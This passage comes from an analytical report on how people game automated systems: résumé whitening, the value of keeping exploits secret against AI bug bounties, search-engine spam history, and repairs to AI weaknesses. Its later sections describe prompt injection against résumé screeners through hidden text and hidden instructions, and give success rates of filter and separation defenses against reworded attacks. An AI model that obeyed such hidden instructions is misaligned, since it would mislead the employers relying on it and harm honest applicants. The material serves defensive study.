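Some people do manage to adapt. *Whitened résumés* (Kang and colleagues, 2016) examined how job applicants from racial minorities conceal or play down their race, for instance by leaving out details that reveal it. In interviews, some minority students rejected the practice, while others thought it essential and used various techniques.

In strategic classification, whitening a résumé is equivalent to filling the attic with books, since both change the input to get a better result. But whitening cancels an undeserved disadvantage instead of creating an undeserved advantage. It also makes the bias harder to detect. Suppose a screener passes 20% of white applicants, 20% of equally qualified minority applicants who hide their race and 10% of those who don't. If nobody hides it, the employer's records show a gap of 10 percentage points. If four in five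 hide it, 18% of minority applicants pass, and the gap shrinks to 2 points. The screener is still as biased, and minority applicants who don't hide their race are still half as likely as white applicants to get an interview.

An employer might notice a trick that lets unqualified people through, because it produces some bad hires, but résumé whitening produces good hires and so gives the employer nothing to complain about. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) gives a similar example from social media, where activists change words or post screenshots to get past automated moderation that would wrongly block their posts. This takes them time and effort, and the posts that get through no longer show that the platform's moderation was wrong.

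The applicants also had trouble telling where they needed to adapt. In a laboratory experiment, Kang and colleagues found that minority job seekers whitened their résumés less when an employer presented itself as valuing diversity. The researchers then sent résumés to real employers and found that those with such statements discriminated against unwhitened résumés no less than other employers did. Applicants could not have learned this from a rejection letter. The recruiters in the study were human, and a language model may not have the same biases, but an applicant can learn just as little from an AI screener's rejection.

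### Who looks when nobody profits

To find such a bias, someone must be able to compare many applications that differ in one detail, and have a reason to do so other than getting a job. So far, mostly academic researchers have done this. Xu and colleagues had thousands of real résumés and direct access to the models when they measured self-preference, and *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* used matched résumés to detect the bias against skeptics of AI. A rejected candidate could not have known that one skeptical sentence had led to the rejection.

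Widely shared models also make auditing cheaper. An audit of one popular model gives some information about every employer that uses it, just as one trick can work on all of them. The auditor can also run the 6,400 trials that a job seeker can't, in an afternoon and for little money. However, researchers usually test the model by itself, so they miss any bias that comes from the instructions, parser and cutoff score an employer adds. An auditor can find that bias only if the employer cooperates or a law compels it to.

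Auditors get published, funded or hired for results that other people care about, so they are likely to test for biases by race, sex or age well before they test how a screener handles two-column résumés. Auditors and exploiters may never notice that a screener loses half of every two-column page, unless a recruiter happens to open one of the rejected files.

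## Whether exploiters keep a weakness secret, sell it or report it

Someone who finds a profitable weakness can exploit it secretly, sell it to others, or report it to a company that could fix it. Someone who keeps it secret keeps earning money from it until it stops working. Someone who sells it gets money immediately but lets more people use it. Someone who reports it may earn a bounty or a reputation, but usually loses the income from it if the company acts on the report.

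### What a secret is worth

Suppose a trick earns *g* a year. Each year there is a chance *h* that it stops working because the company repairs the quirk, a model update happens to remove it, or someone else finds and reports it. Next year's money is also worth less than this year's, by a discount rate *r*. The expected value of keeping the secret is then

V = g + g × d + g × d² + … = g / (1 − d), where d = (1 − h) / (1 + r)

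This simplifies to *g*(1 + *r*) / (*r* + *h*). A trick that earns $10,000 a year, with a 20% yearly chance of loss and a 10% discount rate, is worth about $36,700.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* normally pays at most $8,000 for a way to manipulate its AI assistant's responses. With the same two rates, an exploiter who was sure of getting $8,000 would prefer to report the trick only if it earned less than about $2,200 a year. If there were a one-in-four chance that Microsoft would accept the report, the trick would have to earn less than about $550 a year.

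If another exploiter finds the same trick and keeps quiet, the income falls but doesn't stop. If rivals cut the gain by 30% each year, *d* is also multiplied by 0.7, and the secret is worth about $20,400 instead of $36,700. Baxi and colleagues found that résumé tricks can lose value this way even when nobody has repaired the model.

Selling the trick makes sense when the fees exceed what the seller loses by spreading it. Suppose a lamp shop sells the trick to 20 shops that don't compete with it. Even so, 21 users are easier to notice than one. If this raises the yearly chance of losing the trick from 20% to 50%, the lamp shop's own use of it is worth only about $18,300. The sale is worthwhile if each buyer pays more than about $920. An agency with no shop of its own risks only that the trick may stop working before it has found all its customers.

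### How long software flaws stay secret

Nobody seems to have measured how often two people independently find the same quirk in an AI model. The closest evidence comes from ordinary software, where governments and criminals collect zero-days, flaws that the maker has not yet publicly fixed.

In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a system) from a private group with records from 2002 to 2016. They estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before someone else finds and discloses the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.8% of the flaws in the group's stockpile.

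Ablon and Bogart modelled the risk of discovery as constant over time, so an average life of 6.9 years implies a yearly chance of loss of 1 − *e*^(−1/6.9), or about 13.5%. That is more than twice the 5.8% that most people quote. The average life comes from only the 127 exploits with a clear status and a known starting date, whereas the 5.8% is the median of widely varying yearly shares from a broader set. The higher figure is probably better for estimating how long a particular secret will last.

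Some people in the trade thought even that estimate was too low. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit firm Exodus, put the average shelf life at about one year. By the same calculation, the chance of losing an exploit is 63% each year.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, collected more than 2,600 reports of mostly serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They then checked how often a second person had reported the same flaw. They found second reports for 12.7% of the flaws overall, with rates of 10.8% in Chrome, 14% in Firefox and 21.9% in Android. An earlier version of the paper gave higher rates for both browsers, partly because it counted some cases in which Google's own testing software had found the same Chrome flaw twice.

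### Why the two estimates differ

The two teams studied different kinds of flaws. Ablon and Bogart's came from specialists who wanted working exploits, and who may look in different places and use different methods from people who report flaws to software makers. Herr and colleagues included any serious flaw that someone had reported, and several people are likely to find the easy ones. Participants in programs run by Bugcrowd, a bounty company, rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws but 28.1% of those in the second tier, which suggests that the kind of flaw affects how often it is rediscovered.

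The teams also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart recorded a match only when a flaw in one private collection became public, while Herr and colleagues counted any flaw that two parties reported independently. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that RAND's measure doesn't quite show how often rivals find a flaw and also keep it secret, which is what critics of government secrecy want to know. Public discovery is the greater danger to an exploiter because it leads to a repair, but a second secret finder can be worse for the people at risk.

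Timing may explain more of the gap. Herr and colleagues could count second reports only between the first report and the public fix, and more than 60% of those for Chrome and Android came within a month. After three months, others had rediscovered 9.5% of Chrome's flaws and 20.2% of Android's, while Ablon and Bogart's figure for 90 days was 0.87%. Finders may follow the same leads. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years before two teams found it within days of each other. If discoveries often cluster like this, rates measured just after a first report overstate the yearly chance that someone else will find a flaw that has long been kept secret. But Herr and colleagues think their rates are too low, partly because they miss any rediscoveries after the fix.

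The table applies each estimate to a trick that earns $10,000 a year, with a discount rate of 10%. Discovery by others is treated as the only way to lose the trick. The table also counts the first year's earnings in full, which overstates the value of short-lived tricks.

| Estimate | Yearly chance of loss | Value of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, typical year | 5.8% | $70,000 |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 10.8% | $53,000 |
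| Ablon and Bogart, from average life | 13.5% | $47,000 |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | $34,000 |
| Brown, in Motherboard | 63% | $15,000 |

Every estimate except Brown's values the secret at more than $30,000, the most Microsoft normally pays for any kind of flaw in Copilot. An exploiter with a trick this profitable therefore has more to gain by keeping it secret, whichever of the two 2017 papers is right.

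The rate at which a second party finds the same flaws matters much more to the public. Android had 287 recorded serious flaws in 2016. Herr and colleagues calculate that a second party would find about 17 of them at a rate of 6%, but 63 at a rate of 21.9%. A government that keeps such flaws secret leaves its own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds them. Ablon and Bogart give two reasons why a low rate could favor secrecy. If software has so many flaws that two searchers rarely find the same one, fixing one gives little protection. If the flaws are very hard to find, few attackers will find them. The argument against secrecy is that even a small chance of a second party finding a flaw may be too much when an attack could do great harm.

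Ablon and Bogart also asked exploit developers how the flaws behind their exploits had become known. None believed that a customer's use of an exploit had revealed the flaw. This is weak evidence, because developers often don't know what their customers do, but it suggests that exploiting a weakness doesn't necessarily expose it. A careful attacker can use a flaw against a few targets for years without anyone noticing.

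### Which AI tricks can stay secret

Software exploits take skill to build even after someone has found the flaw, and the median build time in the RAND data was 22 days. An AI trick may be a single sentence that anyone can copy in seconds. Many of these tricks also only work if they are in public text. If ChatGPT recommends a certain dentist, a rival can open the pages it cites and imitate them.

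But competitors can see a trick without recognizing it. The new title that won a desk pad a fifth of GPT-4.1's purchases looked ordinary, and a competitor would have no way to tell which words mattered. A seller who tests hundreds of titles can publish the winner while keeping the test results private, so such tricks are probably the easiest to keep secret.

AI quirks may also be easy to rediscover, because any seller can have a language model suggest wordings and test them, as Nimase and colleagues did. Herr and colleagues make a similar point about software, where a widely available testing tool makes two people more likely to find the same flaw. A high rediscovery rate therefore seems likely, but this is a guess until someone measures it.

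Job applicants have much less reason to keep a trick secret. An applicant who gets the job no longer needs the trick, so its future value in the formula is close to zero. Posting it in a video takes almost no effort and may bring an audience. It hurts future applicants to other jobs, whom the poster will never meet. This helps explain why advice on hiding text in résumés is so easy to find, while sellers say little about what works on shopping agents.

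Publicity also does less to end an AI trick than to end a software exploit. When a software flaw becomes public, the maker usually comes under pressure to fix it, but Germain's hot-dog trick still worked after SEO specialists and the AI companies had learned of it. A trick that everyone knows can also stay profitable if direct competitors don't copy it, as when only one dentist in a small town uses it.

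### The trade in GEO tactics

Many people sell GEO advice rather than keep what they know secret. Agencies offer to make clients more visible in AI answers, and large companies are buying into the business. In November 2025, Adobe agreed to pay about $1.9 billion for Semrush, which sells tools for tracking and improving how brands appear in search results and AI answers.

The open trade in generative engine optimization (GEO) is good evidence of demand, but weaker evidence that anyone is selling valuable secrets. Much of what GEO agencies sell is ordinary writing, measurement and public advice, and there is little evidence that it works. An agency that had found a powerful quirk in a model might do better to use it quietly for a few clients than to advertise it, so the visible trade is mainly evidence about tricks that are already widely known.

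Buyers also have trouble judging what they pay for. Herr and colleagues compare a software flaw to a secret that the finder can whisper to a buyer, along with code that proves the flaw is real. A GEO agency can show a client an AI answer that mentions the client's product, but the sources in these answers change so much from day to day that one good answer proves little. If the agency explains its method in full, the client can use it without paying. Agencies can partly avoid this problem by selling a continuing service instead of the method.

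The nine exploits that the RAND group had bought from outsiders suggest that a secret may not last as long once it is sold. By the end of the study, none was still both secret and usable on current software. Rewrites of the code had removed two of the flaws, and the other seven exploits had lasted 521 days on average before their flaws became public. The sellers may have sold them to other customers too, or may have sold the ones they expected to lose soon, but seven cases are too few to tell.

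Selling a trick widely makes it more likely that someone will notice it, as the moderators of r/biohackers did when promoters flooded the forum. If exploitation does bring weaknesses to a company's attention, agencies that sell the same method to hundreds of clients probably contribute more than exploiters who keep their methods secret.

### What bounty programs pay for

Companies that want finders to report quirks have to make reporting more attractive than keeping them secret or selling them. According to Herr and colleagues, criminals and other malicious buyers almost always pay more for a software weakness than the software's maker does. The leading AI companies have offered no regular payment for reports of most quirks in AI rankings and recommendations.

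The closest program is OpenAI's, which since March 2026 has accepted some reports of harm that don't involve a conventional security flaw (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*). Prompt injection by a third party qualifies if it makes a victim's agent take a harmful action or leak sensitive information at least half the time. A web page with instructions that make ChatGPT's agent buy the wrong product might therefore qualify, but a persuasive product title probably wouldn't, because it doesn't hijack the agent. The threshold would also exclude a trick that raises a product's chance of selection from 10% to 30%, even though that triples the product's sales.

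The program may also reward other flaws case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Few quirks have such a remedy. For example, a preference for text that resembles the question is spread through the whole model, so no single change is likely to remove it. The prompt injection terms also cover OpenAI's own agents, so a résumé screener that another firm built on an OpenAI model would probably not qualify.

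Microsoft requires a demonstrated effect on security. Its guide for rating flaws in AI systems mentions prompt injection that only influences the output, so Microsoft recognizes this as a kind of weakness. Microsoft classes unequal treatment of demographic groups as a "content-related issue", along with false content meant to deceive. People can report such issues but typically earn no bounty. A screener's bias against older applicants would fall into this group. A shopping agent's preference for the top-left product doesn't clearly fit any of Microsoft's categories.

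Microsoft also normally refuses to pay for weaknesses that are already known to the security community or that it is already working on broadly. It has no reason to buy the same information twice, but a finder who suspects others know the trick can then expect little from a report, and so has more reason to keep using the trick while it works.

SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google's AI bounty, launched in October 2025, excluded prompt injection, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules) and alignment issues. Google didn't consider a bounty the right way to handle content problems and asked people to report them through its products instead, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Anthropic's safety bounty of May 2025 offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks that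 would reliably get past its safeguards against weapons of mass destruction, so it would not have paid for a way to make Claude recommend a particular product.

The companies' limits are understandable, because thousands of different wordings might trigger the same quirk, and paying a bounty for each would cost a great deal without removing it. But the limits also mean that the weaknesses easiest to turn into money are among those for which a report is least likely to be paid. Recognition is sometimes an alternative reward. Microsoft may publicly credit a finder whose unpaid report leads to a fix, and academics and journalists earn recognition by publishing. This mostly rewards people who were never going to exploit the quirk.

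### Attempts to widen reporting

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposed three changes to how AI companies receive reports of flaws. People who find flaws would use a standard form and follow agreed rules. Companies would accept reports of a much wider range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith. A shared system would pass each report to everyone whose products might have the flaw.

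Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI's program covers safety problems that a security bounty would have excluded, and Microsoft's terms include legal protection for researchers. Shared reporting is harder. Microsoft tells people who find a flaw in an OpenAI model to report it directly to OpenAI, even if they found it through Copilot. Someone who finds a quirk common to five companies' models would have to report it to each company under different rules. Piao and colleagues also found that many AI vendors have no reporting channel.

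In 2021, Twitter tried paying people to report bias. It released the code that automatically cropped users' pictures and held a contest to find harms in it. Bogdan Kulynych won the $3,500 first prize by altering pictures of faces and finding that the code favored those that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Twitter awarded a few fixed prizes for the best entries, so it didn't have to pay for every variation of the same bias.

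The contest shows that outsiders will look for biases for small prizes when they have access to the system. It is weaker evidence that reporting a bias gets it fixed, because Twitter's own researchers had already found that the program favored women and white people, and the company had begun to show whole pictures instead of cropping them. Few people could have made money from the bias, so they had little financial reason to keep it secret.

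People who lose out to an exploiter may report the weakness without being offered a bounty, because they gain when it is fixed. A lamp seller might be in this position if a rival has taken sales by gaming an AI shopping agent. But the seller could also copy the trick, which might restore the lost sales within a day, while a report might go unanswered for months. Unless companies act on such reports quickly, many of the people best placed to notice a trick will have good reason to start using it.

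## What search engines' long fight with spam shows

Web search has the longest record of people gaming an automated ranking and operators trying to stop them. If gaming a system gets its weaknesses fixed anywhere, it should have done so in web search.

### From repeated words to rented reputations

Search engines of the mid-1990s ranked pages largely by how often they contained the words of the query. Page owners responded with keyword stuffing, which means repeating popular search terms in lists or in text that visitors can't see. Users noticed because irrelevant pages filled their results. When Sergey Brin and Larry Page described their new search engine, Google, in 1998, they complained about advertisers who misled search engines and proposed a signal that a page's owner couldn't set alone. Their PageRank score treats a link to a page as a vote for it, and votes from highly ranked pages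 count for more:

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

Here T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to page A, C(T) is the number of links on page T, and d is usually 0.85. A page that nobody links to scores 0.15. If A's owner creates 1,000 such pages, each with a single link to A, they each add 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.1275, and A's score rises to about 128. A group of pages built for this purpose is called a link farm. Search engines learned to recognize clusters of pages that hardly anyone else linked to, so exploiters began paying real websites for links, which look much more like genuine recommendations.

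Content farms instead exploited the way search engines match pages to queries. They paid writers very little to produce articles on thousands of popular searches, and by early 2011 users and technology journalists were complaining about the results. On 23 February 2011 Google changed its ranking to demote low-quality sites, in an update later known as Panda. Google estimated that it noticeably affected 11.8% of searches in the United States.

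In the same month, The New York Times exposed the best-known case of bought links. J.C. Penney, an American department-store chain, had spent months at or near the top of Google's results for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". For *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search*, reporter David Segal asked an SEO specialist to find out why. The specialist found links to Penney's site on more than 2,000 pages, many on sites unrelated to clothes or furniture. Google demoted Penney by hand after Segal showed it the evidence. Within two hours, Penney fell from 1st to 71st place for "Samsonite carry on luggage". Penney denied knowing about the links and dismissed its SEO firm.

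Google told Segal that it had already caught violations involving Penney's site three times, most recently the previous November, and hadn't checked since then whether they continued. Google therefore already knew about the trick and knew that Penney had used it. The newspaper probably helped mainly by making further delay embarrassing.

In April 2012 Google released Penguin, which automatically demoted sites with manipulative links. Google estimated that it affected about 3.1% of searches in English. Because Penguin demoted the site that received the links, a business could try to lower a rival's ranking by pointing bad links at the rival's site. Google gave site owners a way to disown links, and in 2016 it said Penguin would discount such links instead of demoting whole sites.

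Exploiters also began using reputations that other people had built. They bought expired domain names that search engines still trusted, or paid established publishers to host their pages, a practice called parasite SEO. Meanwhile, chatbots made it very cheap to write pages in bulk. In March 2024 Google banned all three practices when their main purpose is to manipulate rankings. It later claimed that its changes that spring had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%, but it didn't publish the data outsiders would need to check this.

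Gaming seems to have become harder and more expensive over these rounds. Repeating a word is easy, but a link farm takes a thousand pages, and a place on a newspaper's site requires the newspaper's consent and usually a payment. A top position on Google was still worth the effort and expense to many people.

### A catalogue of past tricks

Google's published spam policies ban most of these tricks and many others, including white text on a white background, pages that show a search engine something different from what visitors see, copied articles, and promotional comments on blogs and forums. Job applicants now similarly hide white text in résumés, and promoters plant comments on Reddit to influence AI answers.

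Banning a trick doesn't remove the quirk that made it work. Google allows paid links only if the site marks them so that they don't count toward rankings, a rule it would hardly need if links no longer affected rankings. This is a trick-level repair, in which Google keeps using links as a signal and punishes people who fake them. That is reasonable when the signal is informative, since ignoring links would also discard millions of honest recommendations, but it means Google can never stop policing them.

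### Faster clean-up, more spam

Outside researchers have measured how well this policing worked for some of the most heavily spammed searches. Leontiadis, Moore and Christin (2014), in *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning*, followed Google's results for 218 drug-related queries from April 2010 to September 2013. Criminals hacked well-ranked websites, such as a university's parking-services page, and made them forward visitors to unlicensed pharmacies. A hacked site could be set to forward only people who arrived by searching for a drug's name, so its owner might not notice.

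The share of results that forwarded visitors in this way rose from about 30% in late 2010 to nearly 60% in late 2012. Such results were the most common kind even for innocent queries, such as those about side effects. Licensed pharmacies made up only 0.2% of results.

Defenders did get faster. The median time that a hacked site stayed in the results and kept forwarding visitors fell from about 30 days in 2010 to about 15 by late 2013. But the number of hacked sites rose from about one per 100 results to nearly four in late 2012. Four times as many sites, each lasting half as long, would still produce twice as much exposure, which roughly matches the doubling in the share of bad results. The match is inexact because lifetimes varied enormously, and 17% of the hacked sites lasted at least six months. Even so, total harm can grow while the exposure from each site gets shorter.

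Part of the trouble was that defenders concentrated on the hacked sites, which attackers could easily replace. Many of these sites sent visitors through intermediary sites. The intermediaries lasted a median of 86 days, compared with 34 for hacked sites by the same measure, and only seven hosting networks regularly carried more than ten of them. Leontiadis and colleagues therefore recommend that hosts shut down the intermediaries together while search engines demote the poisoned results.

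The largest improvement followed a change made for privacy. Between July 2012 and January 2013, Firefox, Safari and Chrome began hiding people's search terms from the sites they visited. Hacked sites had used those terms to decide which visitors to forward. The share of search results that forwarded visitors fell by roughly 20 percentage points during 2013. Leontiadis and colleagues don't claim that the browsers caused the fall, and direct links to unlicensed pharmacies became more common at the same time. Between October 2011 and March 2012, Google had also removed search terms from the data that sites received, with no visible effect. It had announced that change well in advance to help legitimate sites, which also gave attackers time to prepare.

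### Enforcement that left most spam alone

Sellers of counterfeit luxury goods used similar methods. In *Search + Seizure*, Wang, Der and colleagues (2014) tested whether Google and the brand owners were hurting the sellers' business. From November 2013 to July 2014, they checked the top 100 Google results for each of 1,600 search terms every day. They found 2.7 million poisoned results, counting a result again each day it appeared, and traced more than half of them to 52 campaigns. To estimate sales, they regularly started orders at some of the shops and noted how far the order numbers had risen.

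Google labeled only 2.5% of the poisoned results with a warning that the site might be hacked. Where the researchers could measure the delay, the label took 13 to 32 days on average to appear. Google usually labeled only a site's home page, while the pages that led to the counterfeit shops were often deeper in the site. But labeling every poisoned result from those same sites would have raised the share to only 3.7%.

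Brand owners used the courts to seize almost 40,000 domain names over about two years, but during the study they seized only 3.9% of the shops that the researchers saw, on average seven to ten weeks after each shop first appeared. The operators sent visitors to replacements for 187 of the 290 seized shops, on average within about one or two weeks. One campaign moved to a new domain before the brand owner seized the old one. A new domain name cost a few dollars, and seizing one could cost 50 to 100 times as much.

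Campaigns did seem to suffer when they lost most of their search results. One of the largest lost most of its places in the top 100 in December 2013, and its orders fell soon afterwards. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google had demoted it or its operators had stopped maintaining it. Another campaign nearly vanished from the top ten for most of March 2014 but kept hundreds of places further down, and its orders held steady, so partial demotion may do little.

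Some of the same researchers had earlier infiltrated a network of hacked sites used for SEO. Wang, Savage and Voelker (2013) found in *Juice* that the network was fairly small and that its membership changed little, unlike the networks that send email spam. They took this as a sign that defenders were putting little pressure on it. Exploiters who can keep using the same hacked sites for months don't need to invent new tricks.

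### How long an update helps

Google's February 2011 update reduced the pharmacy spam only briefly. The share of forwarding results fell by 2.3 percentage points in the following month, then rose by 15.5 points between April and June. Leontiadis and colleagues conclude that the attackers had found a way around the new ranking.

A decade later, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern in product reviews (*Is Google Getting Worse?*, 2024). They collected the top 20 results for 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" about every two weeks, for most of a year that included eleven substantial Google updates. They looked for affiliate links, which earn a page's owner a commission when a reader buys something. An honest reviewer may use them, but pages with dozens tended to be spam or hastily made lists.

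Pages with many affiliate links tended to become less prominent in Google's results after an update, then slowly recover before the next one. By the end of the study, Google's results contained somewhat less of this spam than at the start. But the pages that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo returned had become more repetitive in vocabulary, which Bevendorff and colleagues interpret as a sign of falling quality.

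About 29% of Google's results had affiliate links, compared with 18% for a simple search program that ran the same queries on a large sample of the web. Only 2.35% of all pages in the sample had affiliate links, but that is a less fair benchmark because most web pages aren't about products.

Bing's results improved too. Between February and August 2023, the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70%. Bing may have acted against affiliate sites, or Google's updates may have made some of them unprofitable, so that they closed. If Google's updates were the cause, a fix by the largest search engine can also protect people who use its competitors.

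All three of the longer studies used searches that attract spam, so they are weak evidence of how much spam people meet in everyday use. They also ended before the March 2024 policies. But they covered different kinds of exploiters over more than a decade, and in each case the exploiters recovered from most of the defenders' measures.

### Publishers hurt by the corrections

Some publishers also lost readers because of Google's corrections. HouseFresh, a small website that tests air purifiers, said in 2024 that it had lost about 90% of its visitors from Google, while product lists from large magazines ranked above it. Bevendorff and colleagues had also found that magazines were the most common kind of site to enter the top 30 for the first time, which suggested to them that adding a low-quality review section was good business.

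A publisher's own account can't show that Google misjudged its site, because every change in ranking demotes someone. To count the mistakes, researchers would need independent ratings of the pages that rose and fell. A mistake would be hard to undo, because a wrongly demoted site has no violation to correct. Even a site that does correct a violation may wait months for Google's automated systems to recognize the change, according to TechWyse's *Google Launches June 2026 Spam Update* (2026), a post by a marketing agency.

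### The European inquiry

The dispute over parasite SEO shows that it can be hard to tell gaming from ordinary business. Newspapers earn money from sponsored sections, coupons and affiliate reviews, which readers may find useful. Someone gaming search can pay for the same kind of space solely to benefit from the newspaper's ranking. Google widened its spam policy in November 2024. *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that publishers complained that a manual demotion could remove such a section from search almost overnight.

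In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits the power of large technology companies. As Reuters' *Google offers changes to Search spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026) reports, the Commission's monitoring had found that Google demoted news sites that carried content from commercial partners. The Commission considered this a common and legitimate way for publishers to make money. Google called the inquiry misguided, but faced a possible fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. (The €890 million fine it received in July 2026 was for favoring its own services and restricting app developers, as Ziady (2026), in *Europe fines Google $1 billion for ‘harming’ rivals*, explains.)

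On 30 August 2026, Google stopped applying these manual demotions to results shown in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). The policy still applies elsewhere. Mint's *Google changes Europe spam policy* reports that the Commission welcomed the change and will monitor how Google applies it.

In Europe, Google may now treat the hosted section as separate from the rest of the site and rank it on its own merits. This comes closer to fixing the cause than demotion does. Parasite SEO works because Google presumes that a new page is about as good as the other pages on its site. Separation removes that presumption for the section, whereas demotion leaves it in place and penalizes the page that exploited it. Separation also does less damage when Google is wrong, because a good coupon page can still rank well. However, a separated section doesn't immediately lose the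 main site's ranking signals, so exploiters may keep some of their advantage for a while.

The same page can now rank differently depending on where the searcher is. Researchers could compare how hosted pages rank inside and outside Europe to see which approach stops more spam and which harms more honest publishers.

### Which conditions hold for language models

Google was unusually well placed to correct its search results. It could change the ranking for everyone at once, and it had records of what people searched for and clicked on. Wang and colleagues point out that it also had a financial reason to act, because good results keep people coming back and make its advertising space more valuable. Outsiders could check the results too, since anyone could search for "dresses" and see J.C. Penney at the top.

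These conditions hold much better for a chatbot that its developer runs than for a résumé screener that a software firm builds on a rented model:

| Condition | Google Search | Chatbot run by its developer | Résumé screener on a rented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company can change the whole system | Yes | Mostly, though it may rely on another firm's search results | No, the developer and the software firm each control part |
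| That company sees how its choices turn out | Partly, through clicks and repeated searches | Partly, through conversations | Rarely, since rejected applicants disappear from view |
| Bad results cost it money | Yes, if users leave | Yes, if users notice | Mainly if employers notice bad hires |
| It updates the system often | Yes | Yes, but often for unrelated reasons | Only when the software firm adopts changes |
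| Outsiders can check the results | Yes | Yes, but answers vary | Hardly ever |

Google's AI answers are the most favorable case, because Google runs both the model and the search engine that feeds it. Even here, a correction may not reach every part of the system at the same time. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reports that AI answers used to keep showing content for a while after Google had penalized it in search, and that Google removed this lag that spring.

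Frequent updates help against a trick only if they target it. Google ran two spam updates and two broader ranking updates between late March and late June 2026, according to TechWyse. Its spam updates are meant to improve detection. A new version of a language model may not target any trick, and one update to Gemini made its position bias worse.

Search is therefore good evidence that heavy exploitation can push an operator to make corrections, but much weaker evidence that those corrections last. Although Google had its own records to check and revenue to protect, it left most of the counterfeit shops' results unlabeled, and it caught Penney three times before a reporter called. The operator of a résumé screener has less information and less reason to act. A reporter would also find almost nothing, because only the employer and its software firm can see who ranked first or whom the system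 rejected.

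## How exploited AI weaknesses are repaired

Google could repair its own search ranking, and it stood to lose users and advertising money if it didn't. With language models, the company that could fix a weakness is often not the one harmed by it. If a hidden sentence in a résumé gets a weak applicant an interview, the employer wastes an hour and a better applicant loses a chance. The model's developer loses nothing unless the employer complains to its software supplier, and the supplier traces the fault to the model and passes the complaint on.

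Suppose 1,000 employers use hiring screeners built on the same AI model, and a trick that exploits the model costs each of them $2,000 a year, or $2 million in total. The developer could fix the weakness for $500,000. But if complaints and lost customers cost the developer only $100,000 a year, the repair takes five years to pay for itself. Each employer can instead buy a filter for $600 a year that catches the known versions of the trick. If they all do, they spend $600,000 every year, more than the one-time cost of the repair. Employers that haven't heard of the trick won't buy the filter and will remain exposed. Filters can also make a repair less likely, because the employers who noticed the problem, and might have complained, are no longer losing much. Neither the developer nor the employers count the harm to applicants who lost interviews.

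Deployers also use filters because they have few alternatives. Barach points out that the most convincing defenses against prompt injection involve training the model, which a company that rents one can't do. Developers can do this training. In *GPT-Red* (2026), researchers trained models against an automated attacker that kept improving, and the models also became more resistant to prompt injection in tests not used in training.

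### Blocked, tolerated or accepted

Bruce Schneier's book *A Hacker's Mind* (2023) treats tricks like these as hacks, which use a system in ways its designers didn't intend. The people who run the system may block a hack, tolerate it or come to accept it as normal. Google tries to block link farms, and some recruiters tolerate hidden text in résumés. Polishing a résumé with a chatbot is now so common that employers could hardly reject everyone who does it.

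It makes sense for a gatekeeper to tolerate a trick that does it little harm when enforcement would do more. The filter that Nimase and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 6% of untouched product descriptions. A shop that removed 6% of its honest listings might lose more sales than it loses to manipulated ones.

A gatekeeper can also sell the advantage that a quirk creates. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, an ad that moved a product to the top row would raise its chance of selection by GPT-4.1 from 10% to about 20%. If agents buy 1,000 lamps a month and a seller earns $5 on each, the better position is worth $500 a month to the seller, and the shop can charge up to that much for it. The shop therefore has a reason to fight fake reviews, which compete with its advertising, but not to ask the developer to remove the position bias, because it would then lose this income.

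### Filters and separation in résumé screening

A cause-level repair, unlike a trick-level one, removes the quirk itself or the exploiter's access to it. Barach's ResumeShield combines both approaches to protect résumé screeners from hidden instructions.

Barach's defense for résumé screeners has three filters. One drops text that a browser wouldn't display, one removes invisible characters and replaces look-alike letters, and one deletes phrases that look like instructions to the screener. A fourth step, separation, puts the résumé between markers and tells the model to treat everything inside them as data. Barach tested different combinations of these steps on 72 synthetic résumés with injected instructions, half of which he had worded to get past his own filtering.

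| Defense | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Deleting order-like phrases | 61.1% |
| Dropping text that isn't displayed | 33.3% |
| All three filters | 16.7% |
| Separation alone | 0% |

The zero is weak evidence for separation, because the screener in this test was a program, not a language model. Barach wrote it to obey orders outside the markers and ignore those inside them, so separation could not fail. He acknowledges this and expects a real model would sometimes obey an order inside the markers. The test does show that rewording can defeat his filters. Evidence from AI agents also favors limiting what outside text can influence. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which tests defenses against attacks that adapt to them, designs that limited this influence held up better than those that looked for malicious text.

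Separation does not protect against hidden keywords. A hidden list of skills isn't an instruction, so a model that follows the markers correctly still reads it as data about the applicant. This gap is serious because more than 90% of the résumés flagged in hireEZ's data contained this kind of hidden content.

Dropping undisplayed text removes hidden keywords, however the applicant words them. Although this is a filter, it fixes the cause of the problem here, because applicants can no longer show the model anything a recruiter can't see. But ResumeShield doesn't yet handle PDFs, the usual format for résumés, where people can also hide text behind an image or outside the page. An applicant can also still claim a false skill in visible text, and only checking the claim would expose it.

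### An AI judge that preferred long answers

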